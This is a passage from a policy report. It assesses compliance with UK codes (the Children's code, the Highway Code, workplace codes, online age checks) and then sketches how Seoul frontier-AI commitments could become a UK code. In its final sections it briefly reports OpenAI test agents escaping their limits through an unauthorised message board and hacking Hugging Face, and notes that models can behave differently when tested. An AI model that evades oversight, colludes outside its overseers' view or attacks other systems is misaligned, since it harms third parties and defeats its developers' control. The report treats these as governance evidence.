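None of the companies credited the code. Only five of the announcements mentioned any law, and all five cited European Union legislation. Wood suggests that companies avoid praising regulation in case they encourage more of it. That is plausible, but companies would also not mention the code if it had played no part in their decisions.

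The companies faced other pressure that year. In May 2021 the British government published its draft Online Safety Bill, and 44 American attorneys general urged Facebook to abandon a planned version of Instagram for under-13s. Those events help explain why companies acted in 2021, but not why they introduced so many new defaults just before the code's deadline. Most likely, they timed the changes to meet that deadline, including some they would have made later anyway.

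A count of announcements gives a minor update the same weight as a redesign, and it depends on what companies choose to publicise. So Meta's 61 changes, against 11 for Snap, don't show that Meta's services are safer. Wood also wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed and why. Eight replied, and they gave little detail.

Wood is now independent of the ICO but used to be a deputy commissioner there. The research centre that published his report is a joint venture of the London School of Economics (LSE) and the 5Rights Foundation, whose chair, Baroness Kidron, led the campaign in the House of Lords to create the code. Wood links to every announcement he lists, so anyone can check his count. His view that the code drove many of the changes is reasonable, but it is a judgement.

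A second report from the same centre, the 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives*, covers 2024 to 2026 and records 108 changes across 70 platforms, this time including games and AI chatbots. Only five platforms answered the researchers' questions, and several large ones said they lacked the resources to reply. According to the LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026), the four largest companies had moved away from protective defaults and towards tools that somebody has to switch on, such as parental controls.

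That would be a step backwards, because Wood had found that few families use parental controls and that the controls don't work especially well. But a company that made the obvious changes in 2021, such as making children's accounts private by default, would have fewer new defaults to announce later even if it kept all the old ones. The researchers' stronger evidence is that serious risks to children persist on these platforms despite the protections.

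### The ICO's first evaluation

The ICO had promised ministers that it would examine how well the code was working, and it gave the job to in-house economists who had not been directly involved in developing or running it. The resulting *Children's code evaluation* (2023) combined a consultation with research among companies, children, parents and teachers. ICO staff had separately been checking more than 50 services against the code.

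The economists concluded that many services had made changes because of the code, but that companies had not yet fully implemented it. The report's summary does not include a count of the services that made changes. Some companies seemed to be waiting to retire old products instead of rebuilding them. The cost of conforming had fallen over time, and a few companies saw commercial benefits, such as a selling point. People who responded to the consultation thought enforcement was too slow.

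Most of the figures in the summary are about awareness. About a fifth of children were familiar with the code, a fifth of parents had heard of it, and 72% of teachers knew of it. The ICO considered the children's figure a good result, but that figure is a poor measure of whether the code works, because private default settings protect children whether or not they have heard of the code.

Research found that half of parents helped their children get round age restrictions. Research for Ofcom in 2022 found that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had signed up with an adult's age. These children may not get any of a service's settings for children, even if those settings are excellent.

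### The ICO's review of 34 platforms

In April 2024 the ICO started a two-year programme on social media and video-sharing platforms. Its staff opened accounts on 34 of them, posing as children of different ages, and recorded the settings and privacy information they were given. This was better evidence than a company's announcement because the staff saw what a new user would see. But they did not interact with other users, so they could learn little about what happens to a child over months of use.

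The ICO then dropped three of the platforms, added one, and contacted the resulting 32. It raised concerns with 17. The ICO's *Children's code strategy* (2025), an interim review by its economists, found that eight had changed their practices by the end of May 2025.

| Subject | Platforms contacted | Made changes | Planned changes | No change needed | Still in discussion | Left the UK or dropped from the work |
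|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender systems | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Targeted advertising | 21 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Private profiles by default | 21 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Location sharing | 13 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Children under 13 and age checks | 12 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The ICO wrote that a "large proportion" of platforms had made or planned changes, except on recommender systems. Its figures support this only for private profiles, where 11 of the 21 platforms had done so. Only five had done so for targeted advertising, although another six didn't need to change.

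The ICO had also misjudged several platforms from the outside. After speaking to the companies, its staff found that 13 already had good practice in at least one area, but they had previously rated ten of those 13 as amber or red for risk in the same area. Test accounts can therefore make a service look worse than it is, and presumably better as well.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos a child sees next, are probably the most important item in the table and the hardest to inspect. The ICO asked two platforms to accept voluntary audits of theirs. Both refused and offered to explain the systems in conversation instead. In February 2025 the ICO opened an investigation into TikTok's recommendations to 13-to-17-year-olds and demanded documents, but TikTok appealed and did not have to supply them while the appeal was pending. TikTok had made a similar argument in appealing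 its £12.7 million fine, but it dropped that appeal in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The ICO also asked Meta about Instagram's recommender systems in December 2025, as the ICO's *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026) records.

Companies changed settings that anyone with a test account could see, but the regulator made much less progress with systems that only the company could examine, a category that includes unreleased AI models.

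The programme needed 45 staff, equivalent to about 22 working full time, to deal with only 32 platforms in the first year. The ICO could not give that much attention to every service the code covers. A regulator for frontier AI would have far fewer companies to supervise, so it could more easily give each one close attention, though the technical work would be harder.

### From 747,000 children to three million

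The interim review estimates that the changes affected at least 747,000 children, or 6% of those aged 3 to 17 in the UK. Of these, 519,000 were aged 13 to 17, or 13% of that age group. The ICO combined survey data on which apps children use with official population figures, and tried to count each child only once. The estimate includes every child who uses a platform that changed, so it doesn't show how many had a different setting afterwards or noticed the change.

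The review's larger estimate, of up to three million, counts a child once for each platform they use. It consists of two million users of platforms that had already made changes and one million users of platforms that were planning to make them.

The ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update*, published alongside the review on 1 December 2025, gives higher figures, mainly because it runs to October, five months later than the review's figures.

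| | Interim review, to May 2025 | Progress update, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms that made changes | 8 | 11 |
| Children affected | At least 747,000 | At least 1 million |
| Child users, counted once per platform | 2 million, or up to 3 million with planned changes | Over 3 million |

Some services had carried out their plans in the meantime, including Twitch, Viber and Hoop, which had changed their default privacy settings as promised. A footnote in the update says that its user figures don't necessarily represent individual children. The press release did not repeat this warning. The ICO's *Children's online privacy in mobile games under spotlight* (2025) said the changes had "already reached over three million children", about three times the number that the ICO's own minimum supports.

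The press release also mentions the potential to improve privacy for 11.7 million children. That figure is the number of children in the UK with internet access at home, and it does not measure what the programme achieved.

Some of the successes in the update also changed policy more than practice. When the ICO questioned BeFriend and Flickr about their settings, they responded by restricting their services to adults in their terms of service. That protects children only if the platforms can keep them out, and the update describes how easily children get past a box that asks for their date of birth. The ICO identified 17 platforms that still seemed to rely mainly on such a box.

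### How far the ICO can take credit

The interim review bases its case for the ICO's influence on two kinds of evidence. Staff who ran the programme were "relatively confident" that most of the changes were at least partly due to it. They knew the cases well, but they were judging their own work. The economists then interviewed three platforms, whose accounts are more informative.

Dailymotion, a French video site, gave the clearest support. After talking to the ICO, it wrote a simpler version of its terms and added a pop-up that appears before children upload a video and reminds them not to reveal personal information. The company said it would have acted without the ICO, but later and differently. The work took a few hours, and Dailymotion applied the changes worldwide.

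X stopped showing adverts to under-18s and removed their option to share a precise location. It told the economists that it would have made the advertising change anyway, to match its global policy, but could not say whether it would have changed the location setting. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, also stopped showing adverts to children. Neither the code nor the ICO had required this, but Yubo said the regulator's general expectations made it quicker and easier to agree on the change internally.

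These interviews suggest that the ICO often speeds up decisions that companies were already inclined to make. That is still useful, because children grow older while they wait for protection. But three companies that agreed to an interview with their regulator are unlikely to be typical, and they had good reason to avoid criticising it.

Publicity seems to have helped too. In March 2025 the ICO published a table comparing how named platforms treated children. ICO staff reported that some platforms made changes because they knew the table was coming, and that others that had ignored its earlier approaches began talking to the regulator. A frontier AI regulator could publish a similar comparison cheaply, whatever legal effect its code had.

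### Age checks and mobile games in 2026

By the end of 2025 the ICO was satisfied that the platforms in its programme had significantly reduced the risks from default privacy settings, location sharing and targeted advertising. It wound down most of that work and turned to age checks, where it has had less success. In March 2026 it wrote to six of the platforms that British children use most, including TikTok and YouTube. On 21 May, more than four and a half years after the code's deadline, the ICO (2026) reported that some of the six were taking or considering further steps, but that none had introduced a new and workable method that also respected privacy. It did not yet have confidence in their measures.

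The ICO also began monitoring ten popular mobile games, because around 90% of children play games on digital devices. It is checking default privacy settings, location sharing and targeted advertising. *The ICO Rates The Top Ten Most Popular Mobile Games!* (Naleemudeen, 2026) describes these checks but, despite its title, contains no ratings.

The ICO has not named the games, and it refused a request for the list on 22 December 2025 (ICO, *IC-457280-J7N8*, 2025). It may have good reasons for secrecy while staff are still collecting evidence. But its own review had just found that companies cooperate more when they might be named, so it would lose one of its better tools if it kept the names secret permanently.

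### Whether any service complies fully

The 5Rights Foundation judges companies' record much more harshly. Early in 2026, it asserted in *The Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms* that "no service has achieved full compliance" with the 15 standards. It based this on the ICO's December update, which does not confirm that any service fully complies.

The update can't support the claim that no platform fully complied with the Code. The ICO's programme concentrated on a few subjects, such as default settings, advertising and age checks. It did not test each platform against all 15 standards, so the update would not have identified a service that met them all. One table in the interim review says that an unnamed platform had "applied all aspects of the Code", which may be a counterexample. However, the text elsewhere describes a platform that was still seeking to apply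 the standards to all users.

5Rights is correct that the public has no list of services that meet the whole code. The ICO has approved certification schemes through which companies can show that they meet it. Wider use of these schemes would be a better test of compliance than a campaign group's assertion or a company's press release.

The 5Rights Foundation's *Five years of the Children's Code* credits the code with private accounts, fewer overnight notifications and less profiling, and attributes the remaining problems to weak enforcement. The foundation wants Parliament to put the code into an Act. That would give the standards more force, but it would not by itself give the ICO more investigators or let it see inside a recommender system.

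### Separating the code from everything else

Researchers cannot easily compare services under the code with similar services outside it, because the code applied to all of them from the same day. Comparing British children with children abroad is also unreliable, because companies often change a product worldwide, as Dailymotion did. A British rule can therefore alter what a child sees in Canada, and researchers who found no difference between the two countries might wrongly conclude that the rule had no effect.

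Other laws came in at almost the same time. The EU's Digital Services Act restricts profiling-based advertising to children, and the Online Safety Act brought in duties on age checks and harmful content in 2025. Wood thinks these two laws, more than the code, explain the changes large platforms made to their recommender systems in 2022 and 2023.

Researchers could have studied the code's influence better by opening identical test accounts in several countries in 2020, before it took effect, and repeating this every few months. Where a company gave British children stronger settings first, the code would be a likely cause. Parliament and the ICO didn't arrange this, and nobody can now collect the missing data. If ministers create a code for frontier AI, they should record what developers do about testing and security before the code comes into force.

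Even a perfect study of settings would not show whether children are better off. The ICO's interim review had no direct evidence from children or parents about how they experienced the changes. The ICO planned surveys of both and a final review in 2026/27, if the budget allowed. The Internet Policy Review's *Regulation is working. That might be the problem* raises the possibility that platforms are learning to satisfy regulators while the underlying risks remain.

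### AI chatbots

The code predates ChatGPT, but it applies to chatbots that children are likely to use, just as it does to other online services. If a chatbot stored what a lonely teenager told it and used this to keep her talking, the standards on profiling, nudging and harmful uses of data would all be relevant. The code would probably help less if the chatbot simply gave her dangerous advice, because the standards cover how services use children's data, not the quality of their answers.

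The main British case is about My AI, a chatbot that Snap added to Snapchat for paying subscribers on 27 February 2023 and for everyone on 19 April. In October the ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks to users, particularly those aged 13 to 17, and issued a preliminary enforcement notice. Snap revised its assessment. In its *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the ICO accepted the version in place by 22 November, and the case ended without a fine.

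The ICO (2024) called the investigation a "warning shot" for the industry. It made Snap take the risks more seriously, but the chatbot had been available to all Snapchat users for seven months by the time Snap produced an assessment that satisfied the regulator. The ICO was also judging a written assessment, which can show that a company has considered the risks and planned how to reduce them, but not that its chatbot treats children well.

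The ICO has not yet rewritten the code for chatbots. A mid-2026 Mondaq article reported that revisions would come later, and that the planned statutory code on AI would include good practice on children's data. Damore's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection* reports that in October 2026 the ICO obtained commitments from ten AI companies to be more open about the personal data they use in training and to assess their safeguards more rigorously. Seven of the ten had also signed the Seoul commitments. The newer commitments cover personal data in general, not children's data in particular, but they have an advantage over the Seoul ones because if a company breaks one, the ICO can investigate whether it has also broken data protection law.

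## Compliance with the Highway Code, workplace codes and online safety codes

In research on the Children's code, the code's effect is hard to separate from that of other events in 2021. Road safety offers a cleaner test, because Parliament once made it an offence, overnight, to ignore a piece of Highway Code advice, and observers counted how many people followed the advice before and after.

### Seat belts

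The Highway Code had advised people to wear seat belts for years before 31 January 1983, when it became an offence not to wear one in the front of a car. The government estimated from observations at 55 sites around Britain that half of drivers wore a belt in January, 93% in February and 95% in March (Hansard, 1983).

The sample was small, and rates had varied a good deal from road to road. Before the law, they were around 50% on motorways and 25 to 30% on built-up and minor roads, according to Department of Transport figures quoted in Commercial Motor's *Trial goes full circle*. But no choice of sites could plausibly explain a jump of 43 percentage points in a month.

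Voluntary campaigns had persuaded far fewer people to wear seat belts. Mackay's *Seat Belt Use Under Voluntary and Mandatory Conditions* found that use was stable at around 30% in the 1970s, and *Two years experience seat belt law Britain* puts the highest rate that voluntary campaigns could achieve at 30 to 40%.

The law came with £680,000 of government publicity and the risk of a £50 fine for drivers without a belt, according to Lancaster Insurance's *40 years of compulsory seat belt wearing* (2023). The January figure was already above the previous peak, so some people had probably started early. Publicity may well have helped, but earlier campaigns had stalled while going without a belt was still legal. Experience of the fine can't explain the February figure, because few drivers could have paid one by then. Many people seem to have put on a belt because the law now required it and it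 took only seconds.

Seat belt use in the 1970s also provides a rough test of a weaker kind of legal force. After *Froom v Butcher* in 1975, an injured driver without a belt could lose up to a quarter of any damages, yet belt use stayed at around 30%. This is weaker evidence about how firms would respond, because most drivers had probably never heard of the case, while a company with a legal department would know about a similar ruling that affected it.

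The number of lives the law saved is disputed. *Two years experience seat belt law Britain* reports a 25% fall in deaths and injuries, but police also began using new breath-testing machines in 1983, which may account for some of the fall. John Adams of University College London argued that belted drivers took more risks and endangered people outside the car. His objection concerned casualties, not how many people wore belts.

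### Giving way at junctions

Since 29 January 2022, one of the Highway Code's "should" rules has advised drivers turning at a junction to give way to people crossing or waiting to cross. The first reader to comment on *Changes to The Highway Code* (2022), a post on Despatch, a government blog for driving instructors, asked whether the rule applied only at T-junctions or also to drivers leaving a busy roundabout.

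Many drivers were unaware of the January changes to the Highway Code. In an AA survey of more than 13,700 drivers that month, cited in Cycling UK's *Long-term Highway Code awareness campaign needed for "mindset shift"*, 33% did not know about them, including 4% who had "no intention" of looking at the details. A smaller survey by the charity IAM RoadSmart, reported in Motor1's *Fifth of UK drivers still unaware of January Highway Code changes*, put the share at 20%. Awareness was lower in the Department for Transport's own figures, rising from 36% in January to 58% in August, according to GB News' *Drivers fail to follow updated Highway Code rules*.

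A year after the change, a quarter of adults in a YouGov poll were still unaware of it. Cycling UK's *Most drivers still don’t know Highway Code changes one year on* adds that only 28% of those who did know about it could say how much room to leave when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph (1.5 metres). These surveys used different samples and probably different questions, so their results don't show a clear trend. But people who had heard of the new rules often did not know what was in them. The government had set aside £500,000 for publicity, less than the reported 1983 budget even before adjusting for inflation.

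Two years after the Highway Code changed in January 2022, the RAC polled 2,500 drivers about the rule on giving way to pedestrians at junctions. *Drivers doubt Highway Code update boosted pedestrians' safety* reports that only 23% said they always gave way, 19% said they did not do so very often and 6% said they never did. Drivers probably overstate how often they give way in such surveys, so the true rate may be lower. The RAC's *Two years on, half of drivers still unsure if Highway Code changes* reports that 18% thought the new rules had made pedestrians safer and 31% thought junctions had become more dangerous, but these are opinions. A proper measurement would need film of the same junctions before and after the change, and a count of how often drivers stopped for waiting pedestrians.

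The law explains only part of the gap between 23% and 93%. A seat belt protects the person wearing it, whereas a driver who stops for a pedestrian gains nothing and may worry about the car behind. Making it an offence not to stop would not necessarily close the gap. Speeding has long been an offence, yet around half of cars still exceed a 30 mph limit on clear roads.

### Approved codes at work

Employers have a stronger reason than motorists to follow a code, because the burden of proof is reversed. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had 53 workplace codes alongside about 200 sets of regulations when Ragnar Löfstedt, a professor of risk management at King's College London, reviewed the system for ministers in 2011.

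Löfstedt (2011), in *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, reported that people saw the codes as a vital part of the system. He thought their practical examples could be particularly valuable to small and medium-sized firms. One reason is that many small businesses found it hard to interpret the legal duty's qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable", although respondents to his review overwhelmingly supported it. A code gives a garage or a bakery something to copy, so the owner doesn't have to work out the phrase alone or pay a consultant to do it.

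He found that some of the codes were out of date and some were too long and technical. In 2012 HSE consulted on changes. According to Brightmine's *Health and Safety Executive consults on review of Approved Codes of Practice*, HSE proposed to replace its general code on managing health and safety with more specific guidance, make few or no changes to 15 others, and limit codes to 32 pages in all but exceptional cases. It withdrew the general code the following year. It also shortened the legionella code by moving the technical detail into separate guidance.

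The Law Society of Scotland's *Mending the safety net* takes a harsher view, arguing that the codes add complexity and paperwork and "ultimately thwart the intended benefits". It offers little evidence for this, and Löfstedt wanted HSE to review the codes, not abolish them. But his findings on paperwork give the complaint some support. He found that many firms were going beyond what the law required, and that some wrote or paid for long risk assessments covering every conceivable danger, "sometimes at the expense of controlling the significant risks".

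Löfstedt blamed the way people interpreted and applied the rules more than the rules themselves. Inspectors were inconsistent, and third parties encouraged unnecessary paperwork. The fear of being sued also played a large part. Lawyers in injury claims used standard lists of documents that an employer should disclose, and some employers did not defend claims if any were missing. Advisers therefore told employers to keep records of nearly everything. A strict legal effect clause for AI could similarly lead developers to produce thick files to protect themselves in court and spend too little time on the few risks that matter most.

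The smallest firms may not read the codes at all. Robyn Fairman and Charlotte Yapp reported in 2005 that owners of small British food businesses tended to wait for an inspector to visit and then do what the inspector told them. Their research covered food safety as well as workplace safety, but it is a useful check on Löfstedt's more favourable account, because firms that value a code are more likely to respond to a review of it.

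### Age checks since July 2025

The Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks since January 2025 on sites that publish their own pornography, and since 25 July 2025 on sites where users can share it. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found checks on 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites in June 2026, up from 41 in August 2025. Ten others blocked British users, and the remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone.

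All of the ten most popular sites had checks. In a wider group of about 200, around 90% of the busier sites had them, compared with 25% or fewer of the quieter ones. The quieter sites matter because there are so many of them. Ofcom's *Children’s passive online measurement pornography services report* estimates that people in the UK visit around 20,000 pornography services. Even within the top 100, the number with checks has fallen since January 2026, because sites without checks have climbed the rankings.

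An independent count found lower take-up of age checks than Ofcom did. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) inspected the same 154 popular adult sites through connections in four countries. They found age checks on 69 sites when they connected from the UK, 38 from France, seven from Germany and four from Italy. Their sample included sites popular mainly in the other three countries, which may explain the lower British figure.

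The comparison between countries is more informative than the totals. Most companies that have built an age check for British visitors choose not to show it to German ones, though doing so would add little expense. The UK's rules are older than Italy's, but timing alone can't explain the difference, because Germany's youth protection regulator published its criteria for age checks in 2022, three years before Ofcom's guidance. Lavermicocca and colleagues attribute some of the British pattern to closer scrutiny of large operators.

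A site can have an age check without following the code. Ofcom's code recommends that a pornography site show nothing until the visitor has passed the check. Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and identified 118 sites with checks that the children had visited. Only 45% of these sites worked this way. The others first showed blurred images, images meant to be harmless, or the start of a video. Some of these sites may fall outside the code, which doesn't cover sites that publish only their own material. Still, many sites seem to have accepted the duty in the Act but chosen a method that probably puts off fewer visitors. Ofcom is investigating whether Pornhub, which introduced checks in July 2025, has met its duty.

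The checks have also moved some traffic elsewhere. Daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third. Ofcom examined 17 sites that had never introduced checks and found that ten had gained visitors. One grew from nearly 10,000 a day to around 25,000. Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a person in Britain appear to be abroad, rose from 1.2 million people a day to 2.2 million. The traffic figures miss some VPN users, so the real fall in visits is probably smaller than a third.

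Most of the new VPN users may be adults who don't want to hand over personal details. Only 5% of children aged 11 to 17 told Ofcom they had used a VPN in the previous six months to get round an age limit, although some may not have admitted it. In the device study, 8% of children aged 8 to 14 visited a pornography site in a month. Half of them went only to sites with age checks, and 87% of all visits lasted less than 30 seconds. Age checks therefore seem to work quite well on the sites that use them, but less well across the whole market.

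### What makes people comply

These cases suggest that compliance is more likely when other people can see a breach, a penalty is credible, the same regulator returns repeatedly, and complying takes little money or effort.

| Rule | Visible breach | Credible penalty | Repeat relationship | Cost of complying | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front seat belts from 1983 | Yes | Yes | No | Almost none | 93 to 95% of drivers |
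| 30 mph limit on clear roads | Yes | Weak | No | A little time | Around half of cars |
| Giving way at junctions from 2022 | Yes | No | No | A few seconds | 23% of drivers say they always do |
| Age checks on busier pornography sites | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Lost visitors | Around 90% of sites have them |
| Age checks on quieter pornography sites | Yes | Weak | Rarely | Lost visitors, with less income to absorb the loss | 25% of sites or fewer |
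| Protecting children on large social media services | Mostly not | Yes | Yes | Changes to the main product | Little change in children's exposure to harm |

Drivers speed and ignore pedestrians in full public view, so visibility is clearly not enough to ensure compliance, but it does seem to help. When Parliament made adults wear seat belts in the back in 1991, the share who did so rose from 10% to 40%, still far below the rate in the front. A missing belt is harder to spot in the back, although habit and older cars without rear belts probably mattered as well.

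Social media gives stronger evidence of what happens when outsiders can't see a breach. Four of the services Ofcom examined relied first on software that infers a user's age from behaviour. To test the software, Ofcom compared the number of users each service treated as children with Ofcom's own estimate of how many children used it. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's, so those services may have missed a large share of their child users. People who browse without logging in could account for part of the gap.

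Children's experiences are consistent with this. In late 2025, 73% of those aged 11 to 17 recalled seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, compared with 70% before the duties began. Ofcom published its *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) in October, and according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026), exposure had not changed significantly after nine months. CARE, a Christian campaign group, says in *Ofcom increases scrutiny on YouTube and TikTok over child safety* (2026) that both YouTube and TikTok call their feeds safe and have not committed to significant changes. Ofcom is exploring using inspection powers to check what platforms tell it.

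The case for a credible penalty rests mainly on seat belts and on differences between countries in age checks. Ofcom's investigations also support it. By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, and 73% of the sites had introduced checks or blocked British users, though some might have done so anyway. Since companies have paid so few of Ofcom's fines, they may be responding more to the threat of a court order that cuts off their payments or visitors. Employers' fear of being sued led them to produce paperwork that no law required, which suggests that people can also overestimate a penalty.

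Drivers who had never met a police officer still put on their seat belts, so compliance does not require repeated contact with an enforcer. For companies, though, such contact seems to help correct specific faults. In December 2025 Ofcom reported that it had told 11 providers to do more work on their risk assessments, and all 11 sent revised records or more information. Several dating apps were estimating users' ages from a photograph without a margin for error, so a 17-year-old who looked 18 might get in. After Ofcom raised this, the apps began adding a second check for anyone who looks close to the age limit. Ofcom also deals constantly with TikTok and YouTube, but this has not persuaded them to make major changes to their feeds.

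Cost may explain the difference. A second check affects a small part of a dating app, whereas a video feed determines how long people stay and how many adverts they see. Pornography sites have a similar problem. For the companies in Ofcom's sample, a typical age check cost about 6p, no company averaged more than 30p, and reported set-up costs were mostly in the tens of thousands of pounds. Losing visitors, some of whom went to sites that ignored the law, cost more. A small site that relies on advertising can therefore lose more by complying than a large subscription site, even if both pay the same for each check.

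### A few large AI developers

Frontier AI developers only partly meet the condition of visibility. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and researchers can test a model once it is on sale. Outsiders can't normally see whether the company tested the model before its own engineers began using it, or how well the company guards the model's weights. A code would probably get developers to publish documents quickly, but it would be much less certain to get them to do the work behind those documents.

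A regulator without access to the model and its test records would depend on reports from people inside the company. Factory workers can report a missing machine guard to HSE, and AI engineers could report a skipped test if the law protected them.

These companies would probably pay a fine, but ministers might not let a regulator impose a large one. Ofcom can count it as a success when a pornography site blocks British visitors, but if a leading developer responded to an investigation by withdrawing its models from Britain, the Business Secretary would regard that as the outcome he had warned about.

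The repeat relationship is the condition that holds best, because a regulator would supervise only a dozen or so companies. But it would also need their cooperation. If officials rely on a developer's goodwill to see its next model, as the AI Security Institute does now, they have a reason not to press the developer too hard about the last one.

The burden of compliance is the hardest condition to judge in advance. A company that can train a frontier model may be able to afford a test, but waiting for the result could delay its release while a rival goes ahead. Pornography sites that complied with their duty lost visitors partly because thousands of competitors ignored it. There are far fewer frontier developers, so a regulator has a better chance of applying a rule to all of them, at least for models sold in Britain. Companies would accept a one-week test that applies to every competitor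 much more easily than a three-month test that applies only to those willing to cooperate.

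## Turning frontier AI commitments into a UK code

Britain has little need for a code if developers already keep their promises. Researchers have most thoroughly studied compliance with an earlier set of promises, which companies began making to the White House in July 2023. These covered eight subjects, including testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting models' limitations.

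### How well companies have kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories, nine of which also signed the Seoul commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders try to make its models do harm, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got the point only if its own documents, rather than press reports or leaks, showed that it had done what it promised.

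The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places, and all scored at least 60%.

The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Four of the 11 (Meta, Cohere, IBM and Inflection AI) later affirmed a similar practice at Seoul. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so protecting them is one of the more important promises. But a zero doesn't show that a company left its weights unprotected, because only one of the eight promises was to publish anything and a company may reasonably keep quiet about its security. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own.

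High scores are also ambiguous, because a company could earn a point for something it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after making a promise, partly so that readers can see what changed. Their results are better evidence that outsiders cannot check these promises than that companies break them. The results therefore support giving a regulator the power to see unpublished records more strongly than they support imposing new safety requirements.

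The main Seoul promise, to publish a frontier safety framework by early 2025, is easier to check. In March 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published frameworks. They included ten of the 16 original signatories, though xAI had published only a draft. Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, later graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

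SaferAI chose demanding criteria, and a company can be more careful in practice than its framework suggests. Still, most signatories published a framework as promised, but the frameworks were thin. A law that only required a framework would therefore change little for the companies that already have one.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 and labelled it "experimental". On 16 April, it published a six-page model card, a report on how a model performs and how the company tested it. A more detailed version followed on 28 April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

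Google told Time magazine that it was honouring those commitments and that outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, had examined the model. It also confirmed that the institute had received the model only after its release.

A regulator enforcing the Seoul text as it stood would have struggled to prove that Google had breached it. The text commits companies to openness but sets no deadline, doesn't specify whether an experimental release counts, and doesn't require a company to let any government test a model first. The parliamentarians still had a fair complaint about the spirit of the promise, because millions of people could use the model before Google explained how it had tested it.

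One sentence in a code could have prevented the dispute by requiring the report to appear no later than the day the public can first use a model, even an experimental version. A regulator could then check compliance by comparing two dates. The more important Seoul promise was to assess the risks before release. Google said it had done this, but nobody outside the company had the records to confirm it.

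### Three commitments as draft law

Suppose Parliament passes a short Act on frontier AI that sets up a regulator with the power to issue a code. The table shows how the drafters might turn three of the Seoul commitments into provisions of that code.

| | Set risk thresholds | Do not deploy above them | Publish a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent duty | A developer must set, for each severe risk from a frontier model, the level at which the risk becomes intolerable. | A developer must not supply or use a frontier model unless it has reasonable grounds to believe that every severe risk is below its threshold. | A developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model. |
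| Code provision | Each threshold should name a capability, a test for it, and the result that counts as crossing it. The developer should set it before training ends. | Before anyone uses the model, including the developer's own staff, a named director should sign a written case that it is safe enough. | The report should appear no later than the day of release, and should say who tested the model and when. |
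| Evidence a regulator would ask for | The reasons for each threshold, all earlier versions, and proof that the test can detect the capability | The signed case, full test results including failed runs, access logs, and written objections from staff | The published documents, the uncut versions, and the release date |
| What is lost or left vague | How much risk is too much | The promise not to develop a dangerous model; how sure the developer must be | Whether the framework is any good |

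The third column is the easiest to enforce, but its parent duty could discourage ambitious commitments. A company that must follow its own framework takes a bigger legal risk with every promise it adds, so its lawyers will want to remove the ambitious ones. Companies have also already left themselves room to change their commitments. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If the law required only that OpenAI follow its framework, the company could lower its safeguards in that situation without breaking the law. The code would need to set minimum contents for frameworks and ask companies to give notice before weakening anything in them.

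The duty not to deploy is harder to draft. The table uses "reasonable grounds" because no developer can prove that a risk is below a given level. Tests can miss an ability that users later discover, and some models behave differently when they are being tested. An absolute ban would make every release a possible offence, whatever the developer had done to prevent harm. With "reasonable grounds", the dispute is about how much testing is enough, which a code can explain and revise. A reversed burden of proof would also help most in that dispute.

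A UK code could enforce only half of the promise companies made in Seoul. They agreed not to "develop or deploy" a model whose risks they could not control, but a British regulator cannot stop a training run in Texas. It could forbid the company to supply the finished model to British customers or to use it in a British office. If the model endangers people everywhere, keeping it out of Britain would protect them much less than not building it.

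The duty also has to cover more than public release. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, described an incident that July. Several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Onwurah asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. A British ban on supplying dangerous models would not have applied, because the agents were being tested. A duty covering internal use might have applied, but only if the developer ran the test in Britain or the Act covered foreign systems that attacked British ones.

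Enforcement can also be too slow. The ICO fined MediaLab 17 months after first writing to the company, whereas a developer may decide within days to release a model. Health and safety law allows faster action. Under section 22 of the 1974 Act, an inspector who sees a risk of serious injury can serve a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity at once. An employer can appeal, but the notice stays in force unless the tribunal suspends it. A similar power over AI would have little effect after a company had published a model's weights, because anyone could already have a copy. For those models, the regulator would need to see the evidence before release.

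### Who decides how much risk is too much

Thresholds are the weakest part of converting the commitments into a code, because the other two duties depend on them. A developer that sets a very high threshold can publish it, follow it and still release almost anything.

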